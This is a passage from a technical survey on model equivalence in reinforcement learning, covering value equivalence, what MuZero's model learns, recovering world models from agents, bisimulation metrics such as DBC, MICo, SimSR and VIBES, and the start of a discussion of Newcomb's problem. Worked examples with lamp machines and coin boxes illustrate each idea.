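This applies to a coin box that restarts after the second press. If the box flips one hidden coin and keeps the result for every round, and the agent always presses L, each round's display reveals how the coin landed, and the displays agree because they all depend on that coin. Any model that explains this agreement must therefore determine the coin's value. If the box flips a new coin each round, each coin affects only one display, and another model may leave it out, as the late-coin box does.

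The theorem also holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias and two batches of 1,000 flips. The majority result is nearly always the same in both batches, and they calculate that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority result. They also give the example of temperature, which can be estimated almost equally from any sizeable portion of a gas in equilibrium. This suggests that de Blanc's classical agent could keep its goal when it moves to quantum physics.

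Levine calls natural latents a first answer to whether models that make the same predictions must have translatable variables. Wentworth and Lorell's condition leads to much the same restriction as Kosoy's. If either of two observable parts is enough to determine a latent exactly, the latent is a function of observations, so a goal about it is also a goal about what an agent with access to those parts could see. The theorem doesn't cover the friend who vanished without trace, and another model with the same predictions may not represent that friend's fate at all.

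## Ignoring differences that do not affect decisions

If an agent has one fixed goal and uses its model only to choose actions, the model can be wrong about what the agent will observe, as long as it assigns the right value to each choice. Value equivalence formalizes this idea. Depending on which values have to match, it can be looser than history equivalence or stricter than bisimulation.

### Equal updates for chosen policies and functions

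Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare models of an MDP that have the same states and actions. A model consists of the expected reward r(s, a) for each state and action, and the probability p(s′ | s, a) of each next state. The comparison uses the Bellman operator, which takes a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, and produces a new function:

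T_π[v](s) = Σₐ π(a | s) × [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)]

with the inner sum over next states s′. The result is the expected reward for one step plus γ times the expected v of the state that follows. Applying the operator again and again, from any starting function, converges to the policy's value function, which gives the expected total of discounted rewards from each state. Many planning algorithms consist largely of such updates.

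Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if applying the Bellman update for any of those policies to any of those functions gives the same result in both models.

For example, a machine has two buttons, L and R, and a lamp that is red, amber or green. The colour is the state, and the agent can see it. At each step the agent earns 0 points if the lamp is red, 1 if it is amber and 2 if it is green, and then presses a button. Two models of the machine disagree about L:

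| Model | Colour after L | Colour after R |
|---|---|---|
| Amber model | amber | red |
| Red-green model | red or green, probability 1/2 each | red |

Let v be the points for each colour, and let γ be 0.9. After L, the expected v of the next colour is 1 in both models, so the update for "always press L" is 0.9 for red, 1.9 for amber and 2.9 for green in both. The update for "always press R" also matches, because the models agree about R. The models are therefore value equivalent for these two policies and this function, even though an agent could find out which model is right by pressing L once, since amber follows with probability 1 in the first model and 0 in the second.

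### How many models remain

Adding a policy or a function can only rule models out, and the true model always remains. If "always press R" is the only policy in the set, a model can predict anything about L. Adding "always press L" restricts those predictions. It also covers every other policy, because the update for a policy that mixes the buttons is a weighted average of the updates for each button. Similarly, if two models have the same expected rewards and agree on some functions, they agree on every weighted sum of those functions.

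When the rewards are known, Grimm and colleagues bound the number of dimensions in which a value-equivalent model can still vary. For each starting state, a model has |S||A| probabilities to fill in, one for each action and next state. Each pairing of a policy with a function gives one equation. With m policies and k functions, none of them redundant, the bound is

|S|(|S||A| − mk)

For three states, two actions and two policies, this gives 12, 6 and 0 for one, two and three functions. But the bound ignores the fact that probabilities add up to 1. Each of the six state-action pairs has only two probabilities that can vary freely, so there are 12 dimensions before we choose any functions, and the bound for one function rules nothing out. The actual number depends on whether some weighted sum of the functions is the same non-zero number for every state, since a constant function tells us nothing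 about where the agent goes next. If all next states are possible in the true environment, the numbers are:

| Functions | Bound | Dimensions left if a weighted sum is constant | Dimensions left otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | (cannot happen) |

Two well-chosen functions therefore determine the whole lamp machine. The first gives the points for each colour. The second could be 1 for green and 0 for the other colours. Its expected value after L is 0 in the amber model and 1/2 in the red-green model.

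### Stricter or looser than the other standards

With all policies and all functions, value equivalence requires identical transition probabilities from every state, which is more than bisimulation requires. The recording box, which stores the first button press in one of two duplicate "middle" states, shows the difference. Suppose a model of this box swaps the duplicates, so that pressing L first leads to "middle after R". The original and the model are bisimilar, and no agent could tell them apart. But a function that is 1 for "middle after L" and 0 elsewhere gives different updates in the two, so full value equivalence rejects the model. (On rewards it is the more lenient standard, because it compares averages, whereas bisimulation compares whole distributions.)

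Value equivalence comes close to bisimulation if we use all policies but only functions that assign the same number to all states in a bisimulation group. The models then must match in expected rewards and in the probability of moving into each group. With fewer functions, as in the lamp machine, value equivalence becomes looser than history equivalence.

The definition takes the states as given, so it does not directly compare the early-coin box, which has four hidden states, with the late-coin box, which has three. An agent that cannot see the state would have to apply the definition to something it can compute from its history, such as a belief or a causal state. Grimm and colleagues leave open whether value equivalence could also help an agent learn such states.

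### Why a less accurate model can be more useful

Value equivalence is useful in practice because an agent's model is usually too small to represent everything. Suppose the lamp machine works as in the red-green model, but the agent's model has to give one colour probability 0.98 after L and the other two 0.01 each. The usual way to fit a model is maximum likelihood, which picks the model that gives the observed data the highest probability. Here it picks red or green as the main colour, because amber never appears. The model's expected points after L are then 0.03 or 1.97, when the correct value is 1. A model with amber as the main colour gives exactly 1, although its colour predictions are nearly always wrong.

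Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model in this way even when one is available. They also compared the two methods on a four-room maze, a game of catching a falling object, and balancing a pole on a cart. They limited the size of the models and trained them on data from an agent that chose actions at random. Planning with the value-equivalent models gave better results in nearly all comparisons, and the advantage was largest for the smallest models.

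### Proper value equivalence

This definition depends on which functions are chosen, and choosing too many again requires the model to match the environment in full. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) removes this choice by comparing what the updates converge to. Two models are properly value equivalent for a set of policies if each policy has the same value function in both.

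In both models of the lamp machine, "always press L" is worth 9 from red, 10 from amber and 11 from green, and "always press R" is worth 0, 1 and 2. The models are therefore properly value equivalent for these two policies, but this time the agreement doesn't extend to mixtures of them. A policy that presses L when the lamp is amber and R otherwise is worth 10 from amber in the amber model, where the lamp stays amber, but only 1.9 in the red-green model, where the lamp soon turns red for good.

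Even when the set includes all policies, many models can give each policy its correct value. Suppose the machine also has a screen whose pictures never affect the lamp or the points. A model can predict any sequence of pictures without changing the value of any policy. In the four-room maze, Grimm and colleagues found a properly value-equivalent model in which the agent often moves diagonally, which the real maze does not allow. The errors cancel out, so every policy keeps its correct value.

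All these models are safe for planning. An MDP always has a deterministic policy that is best from every state, so it is enough for a model to give the right value to every deterministic policy. If the model is wrong about even one of them, planning can miss the best policy, since that one might be the only best policy.

### What MuZero's model learns

MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Atari video games and is superhuman at Go, chess and shogi, plans with a model that is not trained to predict the next observation. The model turns the current state into a list of numbers and predicts how each action will change the list. At each predicted step, it also estimates the reward, the value and which actions MuZero is likely to choose, and training brings these estimates closer to the results of real play. To choose a move, MuZero searches through possible action sequences in the model, starting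 with those its policy network rates highest.

Grimm and colleagues (2021) show that reducing a simplified version of MuZero's training error also reduces an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence. The proof assumes that errors in the value estimates vary fairly smoothly across states. It covers only MuZero's current policy, so the result is much weaker than the condition for safe planning. For example, an agent that always presses R on the lamp machine could have a model in which L turns the lamp red too. The model would value the agent's current policy correctly but give the agent no reason to try the better policy. When Grimm and colleagues added a training term for past policies, MuZero's median score across 57 Atari games improved slightly.

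He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how far the real model falls short. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft in Lunar Lander and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic, and the agents could see the full state. The researchers compared the rewards the models predicted with those the actions actually earned.

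For MuZero's own policy, the predictions were almost exact over short stretches, but the error grew over longer ones, up to the limit of ten steps in the first two environments and five in Breakout. So the models are not fully value equivalent, even for the policy that produced their training data. He and colleagues also ranked every sequence of eight actions in the pole task, and every sequence of four in the other two, by how likely MuZero was to choose it. The error was larger for less likely sequences.

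This matters because planning is supposed to find policies better than the current one. In the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training badly misestimated the values of policies that the same agents later learned. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps were too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

He and colleagues then tested the models on planning. They replaced MuZero's value estimates with random play inside the model, so that the outcome would depend more on the model, and ran the search with and without the policy network's recommendations. Without these recommendations, the search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout and worked only partly in the pole task. With them, it improved on the policy network alone in the pole task and Lunar Lander, but by much less than the same search did with the true model. The recommendations seem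 to help partly by keeping the search among actions for which the model is accurate.

These experiments changed the policy but kept the reward. They show that training aimed at value equivalence may not achieve it, which is a problem with the training more than with the definition. He and colleagues suggest that other training methods, such as those that also predict observations or the next representation, may generalise better from limited data.

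A model that predicts accurately in tests can still be bad for planning if the tests miss the states that matter. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) describes a model that matched its environment to within one part in a billion everywhere it was tested. Planning with it earned almost none of the available reward, because the model left out a rule that applied in states the test did not cover.

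### How much of the environment a good policy reveals

Conversely, other results show what a competent agent must have learned about its environment.

An agent with one goal needs to know very little about its environment to choose the best policy. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an MDP with n states and m actions, in which all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand. They prove that learning which deterministic policy is best for a given reward provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, as long as the reward isn't the same in every state. There are mⁿ such policies, and each is best in an equal share of environments, because swapping the effects of actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is.

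A policy contains at most 3 bits of information with three states and two actions, as in the lamp machine. With 20 states and 5 actions, it contains at most about 46 bits, while a full model would need 1,900 separate probabilities. An agent may need to know more than the policy contains to find the best one.

The answer changes when one agent can pursue many goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that receive a goal as an instruction, such as reaching several states in a given order. They assume that the agent sees the state, that the environment is finite and doesn't change, and that every state is reachable from every other. For any goal with at most n steps, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. Its choices then determine each transition probability P with an error of at most

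√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method offers the agent bets on how often a transition will occur. Cifuentes later extended a version of it to hidden states. For P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most 0.07. The relative error can be large for rare transitions, so an imperfect agent does not have to learn them.

Agents whose goals concern only the next state are an exception. They need to know which action is most likely to reach the target, but not how likely it is to do so. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can narrow down the individual probabilities from such an agent's behaviour. Agents need accurate models only when their goals take several steps.

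The assumption about success is hard to meet. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues' agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the formula useless, but the average error of the recovered model was still low and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal will always miss the required success rate for some sufficiently long goal. The paper therefore examines each transition separately, using goals that depend only on that transition. For the same P, δ and n, an agent that does well at these goals has an estimate of that transition's probability within about 0.03 of the true value, though its model of everything else may be completely wrong.

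### Recovering a model from action values

Some agents also store action values, which estimate the total reward from taking an action and then following the agent's policy. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, work backwards from these values to the transition probabilities. They assume that the agent sees the state and that its rewards and policies are known. Each goal then gives one equation for each state and action:

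action value = expected reward + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × (value of s′)

On the lamp machine, the points for each colour give one equation for the effect of L, and both the amber model and the red-green model satisfy it. If we know the machine is deterministic, only the amber model fits, because the value of the next state must then equal a single number on the list. Letcher and colleagues prove that one goal is enough in any finite deterministic environment for almost every choice of reward. Exceptions include simple mazes with a reward only at the exit, where all squares at the same distance from the exit have the same best value.

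Stochastic environments generally require as many goals as states, though fewer are enough if each action can lead to only a few states. One reward may not be enough even with the action values of every policy at every discount factor, and Letcher and colleagues construct examples with any number of states from four up. This agrees with the finding that many models can be properly value equivalent for all policies.

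In practice, a few goals can be enough to recover an accurate model. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to one of four positions. The agents' action values were rough, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the recovered model had an error of only 0.00012. Letcher and colleagues then used this model to train close to optimal policies for goals the agents had never practised, including reaching a particular speed. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward tended to have more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

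The arm moves deterministically, but Letcher and colleagues also recovered nearly perfect models of stochastic mazes with four rooms. Four goals were enough for a windy maze, and 20 were enough for a maze with random teleporting. The agents could see the full state in all these tests, and the researchers have not yet tried the method on very large finite environments.

### When a fixed goal is enough

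An agent can safely plan with a properly value-equivalent model if its reward will stay the same and the model gives the right value for every deterministic policy. The goal must also be a sum of discounted rewards that depend on the states the agent uses for planning. A hidden reward can meet this condition if the designer replaces it with its expected value given the history and the agent's states track that value. A goal such as the square of the total points does not meet it, because two models can have the same average total but different variances.

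An agent that ignores these differences cannot change its goal without learning more about the environment. Suppose the lamp machine works as in the red-green model, but the agent has kept the amber model. Under the original points, it correctly presses L every time. The designer then changes the scoring so that only green earns a point. In the amber model neither button ever produces green, so the agent has no reason to prefer L. If it presses R from then on, it earns nothing after the first step, whereas pressing L would have earned half a point per step on average. *VPFlow* (2026), a method for reaching goals with imperfect models, defines value equivalence separately for each goal because two predicted states can be interchangeable for one goal but not for another.

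The agent also has more trouble noticing that something has gone wrong. An agent whose model predicts observations can compare those predictions with what it sees. But the amber model predicts the wrong colour after every press of L, even while the agent's decisions are right, so a wrong colour is no longer a useful warning. The agent would have to compare predicted and actual rewards over many steps instead.

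A designer who expects the goal to change can train the agent on more than one reward from the start. For the lamp machine, two rewards are enough. The original points and a reward given only for green determine the probabilities of all three colours after L, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

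## Learning which histories to merge from data

An agent that learns from camera images has no list of states to group, so it trains an encoder, a neural network that turns each history into a short list of numbers called a code. It then treats histories with the same code as one state. The training target determines which histories share a code. In theory, a code that predicts rewards and the next code gives a bisimulation on histories. In experiments, most of the benefit came from training on these two targets and applying a simple rescaling to the code. Training the code to match a measured distance between states added little.

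### What each training target merges

Suppose a robot moves left or right along a corridor of four cells and earns a point on every step that ends in cell 4. Its camera shows the current cell and a television playing a loop of 1,000 different frames. A code that predicts every future observation has to record both the cell and the frame, so it must distinguish all 4,000 causal states. A code that predicts only future rewards can leave out the frame, so four groups of histories are enough, one for each cell.

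The second target leads to reward-based bisimulation, which compares rewards and next groups but not the rest of the observation. It is coarser because it merges histories that differ only in things that never affect reward. (Value equivalence for a few policies can be coarser still.)

Some agents store even more information than the causal states contain. If the television showed random static, past static would not help to predict anything, so the causal states would not include it. But Dreamer, a family of agents that plan with a learned model, trains its code to reconstruct the current image, which encourages the code to include the static too. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* gives the example of a self-driving car whose training rewards it for reproducing the leaves on nearby trees as faithfully as the traffic lights.

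### Reward prediction and self-prediction

Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, describe two conditions for a good code. Applied to histories, they are:

- **Reward prediction:** the code and the next action determine the probabilities of the reward.
- **Self-prediction:** the code and the next action determine the probabilities of the next code, so the rest of the history adds nothing.

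Together, reward prediction and self-prediction make the encoder's grouping a bisimulation. Suppose two histories have the same code and the agent takes the same action after each. Reward prediction implies that each reward has the same probability after both histories, and self-prediction implies the same for each next code. Each code corresponds to one group of histories, so both histories have the same probability of moving into each group, as the definition of bisimulation requires.

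These conditions check rewards and next groups separately. They therefore preserve the expected total reward of every policy that acts on the code, but not goals such as the square of the total reward.

Neither condition is enough by itself. In the corridor, cells 1 and 2 give no reward whichever way the robot moves next, so a code that only predicts the next reward may merge them, even though the robot needs three moves to earn a point from cell 1 and two from cell 2. Self-prediction alone has a worse problem, which researchers call collapse. An encoder that gives every history the same code predicts its next code perfectly.

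DeepMDP, a 2019 method, trains on both conditions. It minimises

(R̂(z, a) − r)² − log P̂(z′ | z, a)

where z is the current code, a the action, r the reward and z′ the next code. R̂ and P̂ are the learned predictions. During each update, DeepMDP treats z′ as a fixed target, so it cannot reduce the error by moving z′ towards its own prediction. A constant code would still have no self-prediction error, however. The reward term rules it out only if the rewards in the data vary in a way that the agent could predict.

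### A distance between states

Bisimulation separates two states even if their probabilities differ by one in a million, which is too strict for probabilities estimated from data. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup therefore replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance, which is zero for bisimilar states and grows with the difference in their behaviour. With the usual weights, it satisfies

d(s, t) = maxₐ [ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ W(s, t, a) ]

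Here r is the expected reward, γ is the discount factor, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions over next states after taking action a in s and in t. To compute W, we pair the possible next states of s with those of t, respecting their probabilities, so that the average distance d between paired states is as small as possible. The formula defines d in terms of itself, but if we start with all distances at zero and apply it repeatedly, the results converge to its only solution.

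For example, a machine has one button and a lamp. The first press earns no points. It turns the lamp on with probability 0.5 from state A and 0.6 from state B. The lamp then never changes, and each later press earns one point if it is on. The value of γ is 0.9.

The "on" and "off" states differ by one point at every step, so their distance satisfies d = 1 + 0.9d, which gives d = 10. To compare A with B, we pair "on" with "on" with probability 0.5 and "off" with "off" with probability 0.4. We pair the remaining 0.1 as "off" with "on", at a distance of 10. The average distance is 1, so d(A, B) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

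This distance is also an upper bound on the difference between the two states' values. A is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 points and B is worth 5.4, so here the difference equals the bound. A value estimate that varies smoothly with the code will be similar for two states with nearby codes. A code whose distances match d should therefore share estimates only between states with similar values.

### How DBC, MICo and SimSR approximate it

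The exact distance requires a maximum over all actions and a search for the best pairing, both of which are expensive for a robot with continuous controls. DBC (2020), MICo (2021) and SimSR (2022) avoid the maximum by comparing states only under the agent's current policy. They train the encoder so that the distance between two codes matches the difference in rewards plus γ times an estimated distance between next states:

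| Method | How it compares next states | Distance between codes |
|---|---|---|
| DBC | assumes Gaussian predictions, for which a formula gives a version of the Wasserstein distance | sum of the absolute differences |
| MICo | uses next states from past data, paired independently | depends on the codes' lengths and the angle between them |
| SimSR | draws next codes independently from a learned model | 1 minus the cosine of the angle |

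Independent pairing takes little computation, but it gives some states a positive distance from themselves. In the lamp example, two independent runs from A end with different lamps half the time, so the MICo distance from A to itself is 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5. The MICo distance from A to B is also 4.5, and the distance from B to itself is 4.32.

When an agent learns codes with MICo, the distance between two codes approximates a corrected distance, which is the MICo distance minus the average of the two self-distances. For A and B the corrected distance is 4.5 − 4.41 = 0.09, but their values differ by 0.9, so unlike the MICo distance, it is not an upper bound on the difference in value. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* proves a weaker bound, which adds another term to the corrected distance.

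SimSR gives every code zero distance from itself, but its distances can't exceed 2, so it can't represent the distance of 10 between "on" and "off" unless the designer rescales the rewards.

Luo and colleagues point out that the exact distance between two observations that differ only in irrelevant noise is always zero, but the version based on the current policy guarantees this only if the policy ignores the noise too. Even an optimal policy may not, since it might use the noise to choose between two equally good actions that yield rewards at different times.

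### When an average hides a difference

Comparing states under the current policy can also merge states that the agent needs to tell apart. One example is the early-coin box with a window onto the coin, where a display of 1 is worth a point. If the agent presses L and R equally often, "heads" and "tails" each have an expected reward of 1/2 and lead to "end", so the policy-based distance between them is zero. An agent that merged them could not learn to match its button to the coin. The distance of Ferns, Panangaden and Precup between the same two states is 1, because after L one state gives a point and the other doesn't.

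Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar example and propose two changes. They replace the difference between average rewards with the average difference between rewards, and they measure distances between pairs of a state and an action as well as between states.

The second change helps more. With random presses, the average difference in reward is 1/2 both between "heads" and "tails" and between two independent presses in "heads". By contrast, "heads, L" is at distance 1 from "tails, L" and at distance 0 from itself. The encoder has to separate the two states to reproduce these distances.

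In practice, DBC, MICo and SimSR already compute reward differences from individual rewards in past data, so the result is closer to the average difference between rewards than to the difference between average rewards. RAP, a 2022 method, corrects this as an error, whereas Zhang and colleagues use the average difference as their definition.

They also let the agent learn how much weight to give future differences relative to immediate ones. They added the original and revised versions of MICo and SimSR to DrQ-v2, an agent that learns from images, and tested them on nine simulated robot tasks. The original MICo and SimSR each scored lower than DrQ-v2 alone on seven of the nine tasks. The revised MICo scored higher than DrQ-v2 on eight, and the revised SimSR on all nine. On a task that requires an arm to reach a small target, the changes raised MICo's score from 307 to 963, compared with 572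 for DrQ-v2. The MICo and SimSR scores are averages over only three runs, and results on some tasks varied a lot between runs.

### Testing metric learning in 370 configurations

Agents that use these metrics usually have other training targets too, so a good score does not show that the metric helped. To separate the effects, Luo and colleagues compared five metric methods (DBC, a normalised version of DBC, MICo, RAP and SimSR) with two baselines that have no metric, DeepMDP and SAC. SAC is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and they built all the other methods on it.

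The tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robots that balance, reach, walk and hop. In 20 tasks the agent received measurements such as joint angles, and in 14 it received images. The researchers added irrelevant noise of different kinds:

| Tasks | Noise | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with measurements | 10 settings of extra random inputs | 200 |
| 14 with images | 6 backgrounds, including the original clean one | 84 |
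| 6 with measurements | 5 levels of noise mixed into the useful inputs | 30 |
| 14 with images | 4 types of background, with new examples in the test | 56 |

They ran each combination of task and noise 12 times for measurements and 5 times for images. Besides the task score, they measured how well each encoder filtered out noise:

denoising factor = (N − P) ÷ (N + P)

P is the average distance between the codes of two observations with the same task state but different noise. N is the average distance between the codes of two observations drawn at random. The factor is 1 for a perfect encoder and 0 when P equals N. If P is 1 and N is 3, the factor is 0.5.

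SimSR did best on most tasks with measurements, and RAP on most tasks with images. However, RAP's published settings, which Luo and colleagues kept, almost switch off its metric. DBC, a common point of comparison in earlier work, consistently did worst. SAC and DeepMDP did well enough that Luo and colleagues call them strong baselines.

To find out why SimSR did so well, the researchers looked more closely at six tasks with measurements. SimSR rescales every code to length 1, so they tried a similar step, layer normalisation, on all the methods. This subtracts the average of the numbers in a code and divides by their spread. The table gives average scores over the six tasks, out of 1,000, with 32 extra inputs of strong noise:

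| Method | Self-prediction | Metric | Score | Score with layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | no | no | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | yes | no | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | yes | yes | 226 | 312 |
| Normalised DBC | yes | yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | no | yes | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | yes | yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | yes | yes | 776 | 772 |

With layer normalisation, DeepMDP matched SimSR without using a metric. DBC, which in this study was essentially DeepMDP with a metric added, scored less than half as much. SimSR performed much worse without self-prediction.

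The most direct test used a second encoder that had no influence on the agent's behaviour. A SAC agent collected the data, and the researchers trained the second encoder on one target at a time. Encoders trained only on a metric filtered out some noise, but less than those trained only on self-prediction. Adding a metric to self-prediction generally didn't help, and adding reward prediction helped little.

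Self-prediction worked without rewards, even though it permits both a constant code and a code full of irrelevant detail. Training evidently doesn't usually end at the constant code. The noise in these tasks was independent at every step, so a code that stored it would have been harder to predict. But self-prediction alone doesn't train an encoder to discard predictable detail, such as a looping video.

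Luo and colleagues also found that grey video backgrounds, which earlier papers mostly used as distractions, were barely harder than a clean background for agents such as SAC and DeepMDP. This casts doubt on their value as a test. Random noise in every background pixel was the hardest image distraction. The results cover only continuous control with agents built on SAC, mostly with hyperparameters that earlier researchers had tuned for images, so a metric might do better with hyperparameters chosen for each task.

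### VIBES: aiming at the relation itself

VIBES, the method in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, does without distances and trains the encoder to meet the two conditions directly. It replaces the part of Dreamer that learns a model. At each step, its objective adds

log [ p̂(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) ÷ q(zₜ | history to t − 1) ] + log p̂(rₜ | zₜ, aₜ)

The second term favors accurate reward predictions. The first compares two predictions of the next code. One, p̂, uses only the current code and action. The other, q, comes from a separate network called the adversary, which also receives the full history. If the history helps the adversary predict better, the current code is missing relevant information, and the first term is negative on average. With an ideal adversary, this average is zero exactly when the code contains everything in the history that helps predict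 the next code and p̂ is correct.

The ratio also avoids penalising codes for genuine randomness. Suppose a lamp that affects the reward switches on or off at random. A code that tracks the lamp is hard to predict, so plain self-prediction penalises it. In VIBES, the adversary can't predict the lamp either, so the two terms cancel.

The paper proves that if some encoder and model can meet both conditions exactly, every encoder that maximises the objective groups histories by a bisimulation. The proof assumes an ideal adversary and data that cover all histories and actions. It doesn't guarantee that the encoder merges any histories, since a grouping that merges none is also a bisimulation. The pressure to merge comes from a limit on the code, because the code's mean has length 1 and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 obscures fine distinctions.

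The same noise means that the implemented encoder can never meet the conditions exactly. Gaussian noise can turn any history into any code, though usually with a tiny probability. If the code fully determined the reward probabilities, all histories would therefore need to have the same ones. A second theorem covers this case:

objective = C − Δ − M

C is a constant, Δ is the information about rewards and next codes that the history contains but the code doesn't, and M is the prediction error of the model. Training therefore reduces Δ as far as the encoder and model allow. Nobody can measure Δ directly, and the paper gives no bound on how much reward an agent loses when Δ is above zero.

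The researchers tested VIBES on six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, in which videos play behind the robot, its colour changes and the camera moves. They used new background videos for the test. Average scores after 500,000 steps were:

| Method | Main training target | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| VIBES | both conditions, with the adversary | 701 |
| VIBES without the adversary | reward prediction and self-prediction | 606 |
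| HRSSM | bisimulation loss and hidden parts of the image | 599 |
| CoRe | telling the right next code from wrong ones | 586 |
| VIBES network with Dreamer's target | reconstructing the image | 417 |
| DreamerV3 | reconstructing the image | 277 |
| DBC | bisimulation metric | 68 |

VIBES had the highest score on four of the six tasks, but CoRe was clearly better at making a robot walk (744 against 574). Even without the adversary, VIBES did slightly better than every earlier method. That version uses reward prediction, self-prediction and codes of fixed length, much the same ingredients that explained SimSR's success in the study by Luo and colleagues.

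The advantage over Dreamer disappeared on Realistic ManiSkill, where a robot arm works in front of photographs of real rooms. VIBES scored 562 at lifting a cube and 757 at turning a tap, while DreamerV3 scored 607 and 851. With six runs each, these differences were not statistically significant. VIBES had 3.3 million learned parameters, about a third of DreamerV3's 10.5 million. Without the adversary, two of the six runs failed to learn to turn the tap.

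The codes give better evidence about merging. For each image in the cube task, the researchers found the five images from other episodes with the closest codes. These showed the same room as the original image 8% of the time for VIBES and 41% for DreamerV3. An encoder that ignored the room would match about 1% of the time, because there were 88 rooms. On a task where an arm reaches for a target, VIBES also gave nearby codes to scenes that differed by rotating the arm and target together. The robot needs the same movements in both scenes, so a bisimulation can merge them.

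### Signs of a bad merge

Collapse is most likely when rewards are rare. With γ = 0.9, no policy-based distance can exceed ten times the largest difference in expected reward. If an agent has not yet found any reward, every distance is zero, so the metric trains the encoder to merge all histories, which would be correct if there were no reward to find. Reward prediction doesn't prevent this collapse, since a constant code predicts a constant reward perfectly.

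*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the observed rewards in the metric with random draws from a learned reward predictor. It sets a minimum on the predictor's spread, so two draws almost always differ, and proves that the distances cannot all shrink to zero. But this guarantee comes entirely from the added noise, so the guaranteed distance contains no information about which states to merge. If the predictor has the same mean and standard deviation σ everywhere, two draws differ by about 1.13σ on average, whether they come from different states or the same one.

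The predictor may also help when rewards are sparse. Liang and colleagues train it on the total reward over several steps, so a single success also affects the predictions for the states that led to it. In robot tasks with sparse rewards, their metric did better with predicted rewards than with real ones on most of the three tasks they compared. Their full method also uses the metric to encourage exploration, and its best success rates were 88% at pulling a stick and 98% at pushing an object back.

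A practitioner can detect collapse during training by tracking the average distance between the codes of randomly chosen observations. The denoising factor isn't enough, because it stays the same if all distances shrink by the same proportion.

A code that works well for one goal can also lack information needed for another. If the designer of the corridor robot later wants it to stop when a certain frame appears on the television, a code with four groups is useless, and the designer has to retrain the encoder. One can check for this problem by freezing the encoder and training two predictors of the new reward, one from the code and one from the full history. If the predictor that uses the full history is much better, the code has discarded something relevant. DreamerV4 instead learns a general model from video before it has a task, which requires a much larger network and more data.

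Gaps in the data are harder to notice, because training can't correct a wrong merge if the data contain no counterexample. In Murjani and Patel's maze, data from an agent that always waits don't show that the cue matters, so its encoder could merge the two cues without any training error. An encoder can also fail to merge histories that are equivalent. When Luo and colleagues trained agents with one still image as the background and tested them with another, all the methods performed poorly. The background had never changed in training, so the data didn't show that it was irrelevant.

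VIBES's comparison between its model and its adversary can't reveal such gaps if it uses only the training data. A better check is to collect new runs with a different policy and different backgrounds, then compare the rewards predicted from the code with the actual rewards. Large errors after particular actions or in particular scenes show where the agent needs more data.

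## Environments that respond to the policy itself

Collecting new runs under a different policy is a fair check on a model only if the environment's rule stays fixed when the policy changes. History equivalence, which compares environments under every policy, depends on the same condition. The environment may respond to the agent's actions but not to the policy behind them. This restriction is part of the Cartesian assumption, which treats agent and environment as separate. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call it dualism and consider it accurate for a program that plays chess or video games. The assumption fails when something in the environment can predict the agent.

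### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. It can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already examined the agent's policy and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing.

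Suppose the agent one-boxes with probability p. The predictor knows this probability but not how the agent's random choice will turn out, so it predicts by drawing its own independent sample from the policy. It therefore fills the box with probability p. If the agent sees the contents after choosing, the history "one box, full" has probability p × p = p².

No ordinary environment can give this history probability p² for every policy. In an ordinary environment, its probability is p × q, where q is the probability of a full box after the agent takes one box. The two would match for every policy only if q changed with p, but in an ordinary environment q is the same for every policy.

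The closest ordinary environment fills the box exactly when the agent takes one box:

| History | Predictor samples the policy | Box fills when the agent takes one |
|---|---|---|
| One box, full | p² | p |
| One box, empty | p(1 − p) | 0 |
| Two boxes, full | p(1 − p) | 0 |
| Two boxes, empty | (1 − p)² | 1 − p |

The columns are equal when p is 0 or 1, so the two environments match on both deterministic policies. When p is 1/2, "one box, full" has probability 1/4 in the first environment and 1/2 in the second.

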